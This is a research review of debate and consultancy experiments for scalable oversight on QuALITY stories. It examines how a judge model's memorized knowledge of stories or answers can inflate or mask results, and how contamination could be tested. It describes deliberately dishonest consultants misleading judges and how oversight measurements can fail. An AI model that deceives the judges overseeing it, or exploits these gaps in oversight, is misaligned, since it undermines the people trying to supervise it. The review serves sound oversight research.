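# What the Judge Already Knows: Prior Knowledge and Pretraining Contamination in Debate and Consultancy Studies

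## How a judge model comes to know a story or its answers

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two experts argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less informed judge decides which answer is right. To test whether the judge can reach the truth this way, researchers often create an information gap by giving the experts a text that the judge cannot read. The test is weaker if the judge already knows the text or the answer. Studies of this kind usually use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had two people read a science-fiction story from QuALITY and argue for opposing answers before a human judge, who saw only their arguments and some verified quotations. The comparison condition was consultancy, in which the judge heard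 from a single expert whose assigned answer was right half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) kept this kind of question but also let language models judge. This can weaken the information gap, because a language model may have trained on almost any text that is free to copy, including minor science-fiction stories from the 1950s that few people have read.

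Michael and colleagues write in a footnote that the training corpus of GPT-4, which they used as an AI debater, likely contains their passages. They considered this harmless because a debater gets the full text anyway. But they warned that if a model were the judge, it might be hard to guarantee that its verdict came from the debate and not from prior knowledge of the story.

### Routes through public text

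The most obvious way for a judge model to know a story is to have trained on its text. Pang and colleagues took most of the fiction in their dataset, described in *QuALITY* (2021), from Project Gutenberg, a volunteer-run library of public-domain texts. Most of those stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s. Khan and colleagues used only the Gutenberg science fiction and gave its age as a reason to think that their human judges had not read it. Its age is no reason to think a model has not read it. *Memorization* (2025), a study of what the Llama 3 models retain from books, notes that earlier Llama models had Project Gutenberg in their training data. The developer has not published the training data for Llama 3.1, but the study considers similar sources likely. A safe working assumption is therefore that a judge of this type could have seen the text. Pang and colleagues cut short about 40%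 of the Gutenberg texts, so a model that trained on the originals may also have seen later chapters that neither the question writers nor the debaters were given.

A model can also learn a story without seeing its text, from plot summaries, reviews and discussions. An experiment by Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, gives an idea of how much this route matters, although its purpose was to teach a model the contents of a small body of text that standard training data did not already cover well. They chose QuALITY for this. The model was Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters, and the material it had to learn was all 265 QuALITY texts, about 1.3 million tokens (word fragments). They tested it on the 4,609 QuALITY questions, adding the title and author to each but giving the model no access to the text.

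Further training on the original texts worked poorly. Paraphrases helped somewhat, but the benefit of adding more fell off quickly. Yang and colleagues got much better results by having GPT-4-Turbo list the people, places and concepts in each story and then write passages about how pairs and triples of them relate. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 for every token of the source. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of this text, and the final model achieved 80% of the improvement it would have got from having access to the texts.

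This suggests that a debate judge may learn more about a story from commentary than from the story itself. A much-discussed novel comes with thousands of pages that restate who did what to whom, which is what QuALITY questions tend to be about. An obscure story from 1955 probably comes with very few. The difference could shrink, though. Yang and colleagues cite work in which a language model rephrases web documents for pretraining. If a developer did this at scale, with text as rich in connections as theirs, a future judge might learn the plots of stories that nobody discusses.

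A model can also remember the answers to the questions (answer memory) without remembering the stories themselves (text memory) if it trains on the published QuALITY files, which list each question with its options and mark the correct one. Copies of the questions appear elsewhere too. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long inputs, reuses 202 questions on 20 of the Gutenberg stories, after correcting or deleting faulty ones. Its appendix prints one question in full (why did Syme accept the mission with Tate?), with four options and the correct letter. A developer who filters training data by searching for exact strings from the original QuALITY files might well miss a corrected version.

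Some researchers train on the questions deliberately. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) uses 3,609 QuALITY questions for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, again with only title and author in the prompt, and holds out 1,000 as a test set. Those models are not debate judges, but a developer who mixes public training sets into the late stages of a commercial model's training would be training a future judge in much the same way. The split is random by question, and QuALITY has about 17 questions per text, so almost every story must appear in both the training and test sets. Whether this overlap matters depends on what is being measured, but a debate study would need to split by story.

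Remembering the answer to a question would help a judge model in a debate only if it recognised the wording of the correct option. The debate studies keep two of the four original options, the correct one and the best distractor (the most plausible wrong one), and vary their order, so a model that had learned only "the answer to this question is B" would gain nothing. Recognising the wording would help a good deal, and the model could then ignore the debaters altogether.

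The last public route is through released transcripts. Michael and colleagues published theirs as a dataset for training models. Their human debates revealed on average only 3.5% of the story, and their human consultancies 5.8%. But the experts chose those passages because they bore on the question, and the transcripts come with the judge's verdict and the correct answer. A transcript may therefore help a model answer the same question more than the story would. The transcripts cannot be in training data that end before their release in late 2023, so this route matters mainly for later judges, unless researchers give the transcripts to an earlier model themselves.

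### Judges tuned on earlier debates

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned a judge model (continued its training on examples of the task) in a side experiment, though their main results come from judges that they only prompted. They used 569 samples from the human debates of Michael and colleagues to try to improve GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weak judge. They removed the human judge's last message from each transcript, since it often revealed which way the judge leaned, put the rest into the prompt that their own judges received, and trained the model to reply with the correct letter, A or B. Accuracy rose to about the level of Claude 2.1 without fine-tuning. When they also trained the model to imitate the human judge's written reasoning, accuracy fell.

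A gain of this kind may come from the judge learning how to weigh a debate, or from it learning some of the stories and answers on which it was later tested. Only a training set that shares no stories with the test set can separate these explanations, and here the two sets could overlap. Michael and colleagues drew 59% of their questions from QuALITY's training split and 41% from its development split, using hard questions on Gutenberg fiction, meaning those that most hurried readers got wrong. Khan and colleagues applied very similar filters to the same source, and their main test set for model judges consists of 400 questions from the training split. They do not say in their account of the fine-tuning experiment whether they removed shared stories, so a leak is possible and its size is unknown. The failure of the second version is weak evidence against a large leak, because accuracy went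 down even though those transcripts carried the same stories and answers. However, learning to write out reasoning could have done enough damage to hide a benefit from recall.

Khan and colleagues also put solved debates from the same dataset into the judge's prompt, and up to four of these examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six percentage points. Shared stories between the examples and the test are a lesser worry here. The study allowed at most five questions per story, so if the same four examples were used throughout the test, they could have shared a story with at most 20 of the 400 questions. That is too few to explain the whole gain, since six points is 24 questions.

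Khan and colleagues took care never to give human judges two questions on the same story because, they explained in their appendix, humans remember past experiments, unlike model judges. This is true of a model that researchers only prompt. But fine-tuning can make a model remember past experiments, so a fine-tuned judge needs the same rule.

Arnesen and colleagues relied on a fine-tuned judge for their main results. Untuned GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time, and its stated probabilities were overconfident. They therefore fine-tuned it on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the two earlier studies. They trained it to predict the human judge's verdict and confidence rather than the official answer, so roughly one label in ten may be wrong, and any outcomes it memorised may include these errors.

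Arnesen and colleagues do report separating their test questions from the judge's training data. They tested on the hard questions of the QuALITY validation split (which the other two papers call the development set). Because some of the debates by Michael and colleagues had used that split, they excluded questions that appeared in the training transcripts or shared a story with a question there, which left 433. Excluding by story is the right rule, but it is unclear how fully they applied it. They write that they exclude "some questions" of this kind, which may mean all the overlapping questions or only part of them, and they name only the Michael transcripts as a source of overlap. Yet their judge was also trained on transcripts by Khan and colleagues, whose human experiments drew questions from both the training and the development splits. Unless the filter covered those transcripts too,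 the judge may have seen some of the test stories in training.

### Testing for memory directly

All of this shows that a judge model could have learned the story or its answers. To find out whether it did, a tester has to probe the model, and there are three common ways to do that.

The simplest test is to give the model a stretch of the text, perhaps only its opening words, and ask it to continue. The tester has the model choose the most probable next token each time, so that every run gives the same output. The test is positive if the output matches the original for longer than chance or stock phrasing can explain, though the exact threshold is a matter of convention. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of 200 books 14 open-weight models had memorised, in more than 3,000 experiments.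 Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books in full, and it reproduced almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the novel's first few words.

Boilerplate is the main source of false alarms in this test. Every Gutenberg file carries licensing text, which a model may recite without knowing anything about the story. To avoid this, *Memorization* discards the first 2,000 and last 5,000 tokens of each book. The same cut would delete all of a typical QuALITY story, since the median length of those used by Khan and colleagues is about 7,000 tokens, so a tester would have to remove the licence by hand. Misses are harder to count. A model may know how a story ends without being able to recite a line of it, and if the developer keeps the training data secret, the tester has no list of the books the model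 has seen and can't calculate a miss rate. With a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through the provider's interface, the tester can still send a passage and read the reply. But the provider may have trained the model to refuse to recite text, and when it refuses, the tester can't see what probability it gave the true next words.

A second test needs only a one-word reply, so it suits closed models. Chang, Soni and colleagues devised this test, called name cloze, in *Speak, Memory* (2023), when OpenAI's interface did not share word probabilities. From each of 571 works of fiction, they took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained exactly one personal name and no other named entity. They masked the name, told the model it had seen the passage in training, showed it two solved examples and required a guess. A book's score is the share of the 100 names the model gets right.

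Guessing the most common name in the set, "Mary", every time scores only 0.6%, and one of the researchers, working from the passages alone, scored zero. GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% on the first Harry Potter novel. BERT, an older model, scored near zero on every book except *Fifty Shades of Grey*, where it reached 13%. The researchers found that novel in BookCorpus, one of BERT's published training sources, which nearly confirms that the higher score came from training on the book.

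So false alarms look rare, but misses do not. Michel, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, ran name cloze on Llama-3 8B with 28 novels. The average score was 4%, and 13 novels scored zero, including *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, on which GPT-4 had scored 42%. Some novels in the corpus showed no sign of memorization even though they are known to be in large public training collections. Either the small model had not retained them or the test is too hard to bring out what it had retained, and a score of zero is consistent with both.

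Michel and colleagues therefore built an easier probe, corrupted-speaker guessing. The model receives a book's title and author, a passage and a line of dialogue, and must name the speaker. They replace the true speaker's name in the passage with another of the same gender that appears nowhere in the book. A model relying on the passage gives the replacement name, so one that gives the original name, which is no longer in the text it receives, is relying on memory. To check for false positives, they tested a novel published after the model's training data ended, and all their memory measures were zero.

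This probe is more relevant to debate than the others because it sets memory against the evidence in the passage and records which one the model follows. Llama-3 8B mostly followed the passage. Its accuracy at naming the speakers in unaltered novels correlated with following the passage (a rank correlation of 0.52) and barely with relying on memory (0.09). The model could remember parts of some novels without its results depending on that memory. Michel and colleagues add that larger models might rely more on memory.

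The third kind of test uses likelihood. The tester runs a text through the model and records the probability it assigns to each successive token. Min-K%, the version Michel and colleagues used, keeps only the least probable tokens, say the lowest 20%, and averages the logarithms of their probabilities. The idea is that an unfamiliar text nearly always contains some words to which the model assigns low probability, while a text it trained on contains fewer. An average above some threshold therefore counts as a sign that the text was in the training data.

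Michel and colleagues used the test to look for what they call annotation contamination, in which a model has memorised the dataset's labels, as opposed to the novels. The distinction corresponds to the one between answer memory and text memory in a debate judge. It is hard to measure because labels quote the books, so a model that has memorised *Emma* will assign a higher probability to a label about *Emma* even if it never saw the dataset. QuALITY questions would raise the same problem because they are full of names and events from their stories. The labels for six of the novels were published after the model's training data end, so the model cannot have trained on them. Michel and colleagues matched each of the six with a similarly memorised novel whose labels were public earlier, and found no significant difference in scores. This is only mildly reassuring, because six pairs can reveal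 only a large effect and a comparison between groups gives no error rate for a verdict on a single question. Error rates for tests of this kind on short fiction are hard to find.

The likelihood test cannot be run on most closed judges because it needs the probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies. Khan and colleagues could read GPT-4-Turbo's five most probable options for the next token it would write, which was enough to estimate its confidence in A or B. This is not enough for Min-K%, which uses the tokens to which the model assigned low probability, since these would usually fall outside the top five.

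### Why a minor story is unlike a famous novel

Name-cloze scores show that a model can remember some books much better than others, even among books it may well have trained on. For each book, Chang and colleagues took ten-word strings from ten passages and counted exact matches on the web and in two public training corpora. The rank correlation between this count and GPT-4's score was 0.70 to 0.84 for works published before 1928 and 0.21 to 0.41 for later works, depending on where they searched. Strings from *Alice* averaged 2,590 Google results, and GPT-4 scored 98% on the book. Strings from *Anne of Green Gables* averaged 279, and it scored 54%. Chang and colleagues suspect that a book's popularity increases both the number of copies on the web and the model's memory of it, since popular books also appear in more corpora and are quoted more often. They do not claim that the web copies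 directly cause the memory.

In their breakdown by genre, GPT-4 scored 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy, against 5.4% on horror and 2.9% on romance. The titles that stand out in the first group are famous ones such as *Dune* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, so the result does not carry over to the forgotten stories in QuALITY, even though QuALITY's fiction is mostly science fiction. Those stories are in the public domain, like *Alice*, but that is better evidence that a model has seen them than that it remembers them. *Memorization* separates these two factors by selecting its 32 Gutenberg books both by their number of ratings on the reader site Goodreads, as a stand-in for how many copies exist elsewhere, and by whether Gutenberg added them before or after the model's training data ends.

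How well a judge knows a book depends on the model as well as the book. On *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, GPT-4 scored 72% and the older ChatGPT 11%. This gap is consistent with earlier work, cited by Chang and colleagues, which found that larger models memorise more, but OpenAI has not disclosed the size or training data of either model. A research group that upgrades its judge therefore has to test again, because a clean result for the old model does not carry over to the new one.

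A small body of text is also harder for a model to remember because, Yang and colleagues argue, it gives the model too few chances to learn each fact. Their poor results from training an eight-billion-parameter model on the QuALITY texts alone support this. But remembering one fact about a story's ending can be enough for a judge to answer a two-option question, and a continuation test or name cloze might not detect that memory.

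Short stories are also awkward to test. A 7,000-token story holds at most 175 separate 40-token passages, and only a fraction of those will contain exactly one name, so almost no QuALITY story could supply the 100 such passages that Chang and colleagues required of each book. A tester would have to pool many stories and could score only the collection as a whole. The continuation test would be simpler, and the likelihood test would also be possible on an open-weight judge such as Mixtral, one of the models Khan and colleagues used.

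No continuation, name-cloze or likelihood test of a debate judge on QuALITY stories is easy to find, though one may exist. The closest published checks are closed-book. Yang and colleagues name the story and its author and ask the question without the text. Khan and colleagues give an untuned judge only the question and the two answers, partly to see whether the dataset has contaminated its training.

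## What the question-only baseline measures and what it misses

Khan and colleagues ran a question-only baseline, which they call the naive judge, in which the judge chooses between the two answers without seeing a transcript. Everything else should match the debate experiment, so if the debate judge was fine-tuned, the baseline should use the same fine-tuned model. Models tend to favour an option because of its position, so the judge should see every question twice, with the options swapped the second time, and its score should be the average of the two runs.

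The question-only baseline is older than debate experiments. Researchers who build reading-comprehension datasets have long withheld the passage to see how many questions a model can answer without it. In natural language inference, where a model must decide whether a premise supports a hypothesis, the corresponding test shows only the hypothesis. A more extreme version shows only the answer options. Models often beat chance on such tests because people tend to write right and wrong answers differently. For example, a correct option may be longer or more carefully qualified.

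Researchers have used the question-only baseline to look for faults in a dataset. Debate researchers use it to find out what the judge already knows, but a single score doesn't separate the judge's knowledge from the dataset's faults. A judge can choose correctly because it remembers the story, because it remembers the test, or because the correct option looks right.

### What Khan and colleagues found

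Khan and colleagues ran the baseline on their QuALITY questions with both model and human judges, and their results are the most complete available for this kind of debate.

| What the judge receives | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full text of the story | 92.5% | 89% (borrowed figure) |

Khan and colleagues took the 89% figure from QuALITY's creators, who measured the accuracy of readers with unlimited time on the hard questions. Khan and colleagues did not test people with the full text themselves. They treat 89% as a lower bound because they kept only questions that every such reader had answered correctly.

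The model's 48% is slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, so there is no obvious sign of contamination. The human baseline is harder to interpret because it used different questions from the main test. The main test used 47 questions, while the 60% comes from 480 choices that judges made on 24 others. Because the baseline began in January 2024, three weeks after the main test started, the rule against giving people the same story twice ruled out the original 47. The 28-point difference between 60% and 88% may therefore partly reflect the change in questions as well as the change in conditions. Human accuracy in debates without judge interaction ranged from 86% to 92% across the study's experiments, each of which used a new batch of questions. Some of that range comes from changes in the debaters and their prompts, so the effect of the batch alone is probably a few points, at least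 in debate. It could be larger when people see only the question.

Khan and colleagues also compared judge models on a larger set of 400 questions. Stronger models had higher baselines and did better in debate, while consultancy accuracy barely improved. The baseline would rise if larger models remembered more of the stories, or if they were better at working out which answer a question writer probably had in mind. The trend is therefore a reason to run the baseline separately for every judge, but it does not show how the stronger judges chose their answers.

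### Why people with no opinion can still guess

Michael and colleagues instead had the judge in each debate read the question and state a probability for each answer before either debater had written anything. In 91% of debates the judge gave both answers a probability between 45% and 55%, and in 97% between 35% and 65%. They cite this to support their claim that judges could almost never guess the answer from prior knowledge.

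An advantage of starting credences over a separate baseline is that they come from the same person and question as the final verdict. Michael and colleagues use them to calculate how much information the judge gains per round. They take the logarithm of the ratio of the final to the starting probability of the correct answer, then average it over the rounds. Human debates conveyed 0.09 bits per round, and the other conditions conveyed 0.01 or less.

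However, the credences measure how strongly the judges leaned, not how often they leaned the right way. Someone who thinks one answer is very slightly more likely will report something like 50% or 52%, but if a researcher makes them choose, that slight leaning decides their answer. In an example from Arnesen and colleagues, the question is why a family is travelling together, and the options are that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets or that they hope to make money. Someone who has never seen the story might lean towards colonisation because it sounds like science fiction, or towards money because the missionaries seem an odd detail to invent. Neither thought justifies much confidence, but if such thoughts are right somewhat more often than wrong, people will score above 50% without knowing anything about the stories.

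If Michael and colleagues' judges were perfectly calibrated, their initial credences would imply an accuracy of at most about 57%. A perfectly calibrated judge who gives an answer 55% is right 55% of the time. In the most favourable case, 91% of the judgements would be right 55% of the time, 6% would be right 65% of the time, and 3% would always be right. Khan and colleagues measured 60%, which is a little higher. The difference could be due to chance or to the different questions, or people may understate their hunches. Human judges of debates were mostly underconfident in both studies, and Michael and colleagues' judges had little reason to report a hunch precisely, because their score depended on the probability they gave at the end.

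Practice may also make experienced judges better than newcomers at guessing answers about a story that neither group has read. Michael and colleagues told participants how the questions had been written, asked judges to pick the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, and gave them the correct answer after every debate. Khan and colleagues gave their judges no feedback after the initial training, but those judges had worked through several batches of QuALITY questions before the baseline.

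Hunches can also mislead. Michael and colleagues read the debates in which human judges chose wrongly and found that in 29% of them the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition. Khan and colleagues put only 5% of debate errors in a similar category. The two groups defined their categories differently, so the gap may not mean much.

### From a score to a known fraction

To estimate how much a judge knows, we need to separate knowledge from guessing. Suppose the judge knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and always gets these right. It guesses the rest and is right with probability *g*, which can be called the guessability of the questions. Its question-only accuracy *A* is then

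*A* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*A* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

A debate study measures *A* but not *g*. With two options, 0.5 is a natural assumption for *g*, and the table shows how much depends on it.

| Question-only accuracy | *k* if *g* = 0.4 | *k* if *g* = 0.5 | *k* if *g* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.13 | below zero | below zero |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

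The assumed value of *g* matters a great deal when accuracy is near 50% but little when accuracy is high, since a judge that scores 85% must know most of the answers on any plausible value. For the human judges of Khan and colleagues, a *g* of 0.5 would imply that they knew a fifth of the answers, though these came from obscure stories that they had probably never read. More likely, they knew almost none and their *g* was about 0.6. But if we use 0.6 for the model judge as well, *k* comes out negative, which is impossible. Either the model guesses worse than people do, or the two sets of questions differ, or the small samples are misleading.

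For a model, *g* may be lower than 0.5 because the debate studies keep only questions that most hurried readers got wrong. These readers had 45 seconds with the story, so they must often have chosen whatever looked most plausible. Keeping the questions they missed would tend to remove those whose right answer looks plausible and leave many where a wrong answer looks better. The studies also keep the best distractor as the wrong option. If this pushes *g* down to 0.4, a judge that scores 48% knows the answer to about one question in eight, even though its score looks like chance.

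This is an inference, and the filter may not be strong enough to have this effect. The hurried readers chose from four options, while the judge chooses from two. Suppose that 40% of hurried readers chose the right answer and 20% chose each of the wrong ones. The question would pass the filter because most of them got it wrong, but someone choosing between two options on the same grounds would usually be right. On another question, 20% might choose the right answer and 60% the best distractor, and then the guesser would usually be wrong. The guesser's average accuracy depends on how common each kind of question is. The human score of 60% is some evidence that the first kind is common, at least for people.

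The formula also assumes that the judge either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model that half remembers a story may know that the hero survives without knowing why, which could raise its chance of being right from 50% to 70%. In that case, *k* is best read as the equivalent share of answers known outright. A judge with weak knowledge of many stories can have the same *k* as a judge with perfect knowledge of a few, but debaters might find it much easier to change the first judge's mind.

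### What a small test can miss

Even if *g* were exactly 0.5, a score of 48% on 47 questions would be compatible with considerable prior knowledge. The standard error would be about 7 percentage points, so the 95% interval would reach about 62%, which corresponds to a *k* of nearly 0.25. With 400 questions, the same score would have a standard error of 2.5 points and an interval ending at about 53%, so *k* could be no higher than about 0.06. A researcher therefore needs hundreds of questions to use a baseline near chance as evidence that a judge has little prior knowledge. Testing a model judge on that many takes little compute, since each question requires only two short replies.

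The human baseline has a less obvious version of this problem. It rests on 480 choices, which would give an interval of about 56% to 64% if they were independent. But there were only 24 questions, so each received about 20 choices, and people who see the same two options are likely to have similar hunches. If everyone always agreed on a question, the study would in effect have 24 observations, and the interval would run from about 40% to 80%. The correct interval is somewhere between these two in width and may include 50%.

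Running both answer orders provides information that the average hides, though it does not double the number of questions. If a judge picks the first option regardless of content, it will be right in one order and wrong in the other, scoring 50% on that question. Only the questions on which it picks the same answer both times provide evidence of what it knows or finds plausible. An accuracy of 48% means that the share of questions it gets wrong in both orders is four percentage points higher than the share it gets right in both. A judge could get this score by being consistently right on 2% of questions and wrong on 6%, or right on 30% and wrong on 34%. The second judge has consistent preferences on 64% of the questions, and some of these may come from memorization. A study would have to publish both shares for readers to distinguish the two judges.

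A judge's high stated confidence in its answer to a bare question is weak evidence that it remembers the answer. When Khan and colleagues swapped the positions of the answers, GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its choice and remained more than 98% confident.

### When the transcript brings back a memory

A more serious limitation is that the bare question may not give the judge enough to recognise the story. The question about the travelling family contains no name, place or date, so a model that learned the story well in training could still fail to identify which family the question is about. In the debate that Arnesen and colleagues print, the opening speeches name Reba and Grampa and quote them both. These details are far more likely than the question to make a model recall the story, if it has any memory of it.

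The question-only score would then be at chance, but the judge would still use prior knowledge in the debate. Its improvement would be credited to the debaters' arguments, even though part of it came from the judge's memory of the story, prompted by names and quotations in the debate. How often this happens is unknown. It should be rarer when the question already names the main characters, and it can only happen if the model has some memory of the story.

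Khan and colleagues ran debates in which the experts could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when it saw only quotations and least accurately when it saw only arguments. They attribute this to experts being able to lie more easily in their own words than in verified quotations. That probably explains much of the difference, but a judge that recognised the story from the quoted sentences would produce the same pattern.

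A similar ambiguity arises in training. Arnesen and colleagues found that their fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the version they started from, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Over the same training, consultants quoted 70% fewer words, although this trend was barely significant, and accuracy did not improve. The natural explanation is that more quotations give the judge more evidence, but they also give it more chances to remember the story. If that effect were large, better debaters could appear to reveal more of the truth because they make the story easier to identify. A question-only baseline would not show this, because it stays the same as the debaters improve.

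A researcher could test for this kind of recall by giving the judge the question along with the characters' names, the setting and a few quotations about as long as those in a debate, none of which bears on the answer. The judge would then choose between the same two options, again in both orders. If it did much better than with the question alone, that would suggest that the details had prompted recall.

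The details might also help without prompting recall, since a quotation can reveal that a story is a comedy or that a character is greedy, which makes guessing easier for anyone. To test this, the researcher could give the same material to people who have not read the story. If the model improves and they do not, recall is the more likely explanation. The researcher could also change the names and paraphrase the quotations, so that the judge gets the same information but cannot recognise the story as easily. If the improvement then disappears, it probably came from memory.

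This control would still underestimate the problem, because the researcher has to leave out the passages close to the answer in the story, which are the most likely to trigger recall of it. If neutral details make no difference, the debaters' quotations still might. That result would at least rule out the simplest case, in which the judge can recall the whole plot from the characters' names.

### Baselines in other debate studies

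The question-only baseline takes little work to run, yet QuALITY studies after Khan and colleagues have not always reported one. In their main results, Arnesen and colleagues give accuracies for debate (77%) and three forms of consultancy (68%, 72% and 75%), but no question-only score. Readers can therefore compare the protocols but cannot tell how much of the 68% the judge would have achieved from the question alone. The omission matters more than usual because the judge had been trained on transcripts about QuALITY stories. That training would also make the baseline awkward to measure, since the judge might respond strangely to a prompt without a transcript.

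Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used QuALITY debates to improve the written instructions that debaters receive. Qwen2.5 models of three sizes acted as debaters and judges. In one version, they kept the instructions that won the most debates, and in another, those that led the judge to the right answer. They report that selecting for wins produced a smaller gap in accuracy between training questions and new ones. They also write that withholding the story prevents the judge from relying on background knowledge, but report no question-only score to support this.

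The questions Reedi and colleagues chose make the claim less safe than it would be in the earlier studies. They took the shortest texts first and do not list a restriction to Gutenberg fiction among their filters. QuALITY also contains articles from the magazine *Slate*, which Khan and colleagues used in one experiment because they fit into a smaller context window than the stories. Taking the shortest texts first therefore probably favours magazine articles, about which a judge may well have useful general knowledge. Guessing may also be easier because Reedi and colleagues used the option listed after the correct one in the dataset as the wrong answer, instead of the best distractor.

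Some tests used as few as three questions, and the largest reported advantage, 13.94 percentage points, comes from one of these. If a judge already knows the answer to one of the three questions, that question alone can shift accuracy by a large amount. Both versions of the experiment had this problem, so prior knowledge cannot easily explain why one did better. But it could change the size of the difference, and a question-only baseline for each set of questions would show whether this is a concern.

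Researchers using other datasets run such comparisons more often, but the comparisons do not all measure the same thing. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) includes a naive judge alongside debate and consultancy, with GPT-4o mini judging 100 school mathematics problems. The judge can work out these answers itself, so a high score may reflect arithmetic rather than memory. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a problem and one proposed answer, and the baseline is its verdict without any argument. In such a test, *g* need not be near 0.5. If the stronger model is right 80% of the time, a judge that approves every answer will also be right 80% of the time.

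George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024), in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, trained their baseline. Their "blind" judge learned from the correct answers to the same questions as the regular judge, but without seeing any debates. This is the closest equivalent of the older hypothesis-only tests, because a model can learn during training whatever patterns distinguish right options from wrong ones, and a judge that is only prompted may overlook them. The blind judge is therefore a fairer comparison for a study with a fine-tuned judge, which could have learned the same patterns during its own training. However, a blind judge's high score doesn't show whether it relied on these patterns or on memory.

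Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate. Like the starting credences of Michael and colleagues, the pre-debate responses measure prior knowledge on the same questions as the final verdict, but judges must also choose an answer, so even slight leanings count. Judges who have committed to an answer may then be reluctant to change it. The questions concern scientific and technological developments, and judges can draw on general knowledge, so the scores are not direct evidence about QuALITY.

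A recent model may know many of the answers before anyone has argued. When no attempt was made to influence its initial beliefs, GPT-5.2 chose correctly 84.85% of the time before the debate and 90.40% after it. If the chance of guessing correctly (*g*) is 0.5, it knew about 70% of the answers in advance. Claude Sonnet 4 started at about the same level, 85.26%, but fell to 78.95% after the debate. The fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). If the fall is real, a high question-only score does not guarantee that a judge will rely on what it knows after hearing the arguments.

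## How leaked knowledge changes the measured results

How much a judge's prior knowledge distorts a debate study's results depends on whether the study reports an accuracy, a difference between two protocols, or the performance gap recovered (PGR). PGR is the share of the gap between the question-only and full-text scores that a protocol closes.

The known fraction *k* gives a simple way to work this out. Assume that the judge answers the questions it knows correctly whatever the experts say, and that on the others it behaves like a judge that knows nothing. If a protocol's accuracy would be *X* without any memory, the study will measure

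*k* + (1 − *k*)*X*.

The table applies this formula to the model-judge figures from Khan and colleagues, assuming that their judge knew none of the answers beforehand.

| | No memory | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 58.4% | 79.2% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 63.2% | 81.6% |
| Debate | 76% | 80.8% | 90.4% |
| Full text | 92.5% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Debate minus consultancy | 22 points | 17.6 points | 8.8 points |
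| PGR of debate | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Both values of *k* are assumptions for illustration, not estimates for any real judge.

Memory adds *k*(1 − *X*) to each score, so it raises the lowest scores most. With *k* = 0.2, the question-only score rises by 10.4 points and the debate score by 4.8. Every difference between two protocols is multiplied by 1 − *k*, so the gaps shrink but the protocols keep their order. PGR is the ratio of two such differences, so the factor cancels and PGR stays the same.

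Ratios of error rates are equally stable. Without memory, the judge is wrong in 46% of consultancies and 24% of debates. With *k* = 0.2, these rates fall to 36.8% and 19.2%, so consultancy still produces almost twice as many errors as debate. Khan and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts raised debate accuracy by four percentage points, which removed 19% of the errors. If this model is right, the 19% figure is the better guide to what voting would do for a judge with different memories.

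However, PGR becomes harder to measure. Without memory, the question-only and full-text scores are 44.5 points apart, so a two-point error in debate accuracy changes PGR by less than 0.05. At *k* = 0.6, the scores are 17.8 points apart and the same error changes PGR by 0.11. Comparisons between protocols also become less precise, because a question that the judge answers from memory provides no evidence about which protocol is better. At *k* = 0.2, a study with 400 questions provides about as much evidence as one with 320 questions and a judge with no prior knowledge.

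### Honest and dishonest consultants

For model judges, Khan and colleagues ran one consultancy for the correct answer and another for the incorrect one, then averaged the two accuracies. That average can hide a large difference. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time with an honest consultant and 40% with a dishonest one (these figures are also invented). If it also remembers a fifth of the answers, its accuracy rises by two points to 92% with the honest consultant and by 12 points to 52% with the dishonest one. The average rises from 65% to 72%.

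The main worry about consultancy is that a dishonest expert will mislead the judge. Khan and colleagues read the consultancies in which human judges chose wrongly and found that in 74% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. A judge that remembers the answer does not need that evidence, so a study with such a judge would underestimate the harm a dishonest consultant could do to one that depended on the consultant.

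The judge would also look less deferential than it is. In the example, it sides with the consultant 75% of the time without memory and 70% with it. The untuned judge of Arnesen and colleagues agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. If it had known a fifth of the answers, it would have needed to agree on about 78% of the other questions to reach that rate.

Memory would also limit how far accuracy can fall as consultants become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy declined as they optimised the consultants, and they drew the trend towards a point where the consultant always wins and the judge is right half the time. With a judge at *k* = 0.2, even a perfectly persuasive consultant would win only 90% of the time, because it would lose whenever it argued against an answer the judge remembered, and accuracy would stop falling at 60%. A researcher who saw accuracy level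 off there might conclude that consultancy is safer than it is.

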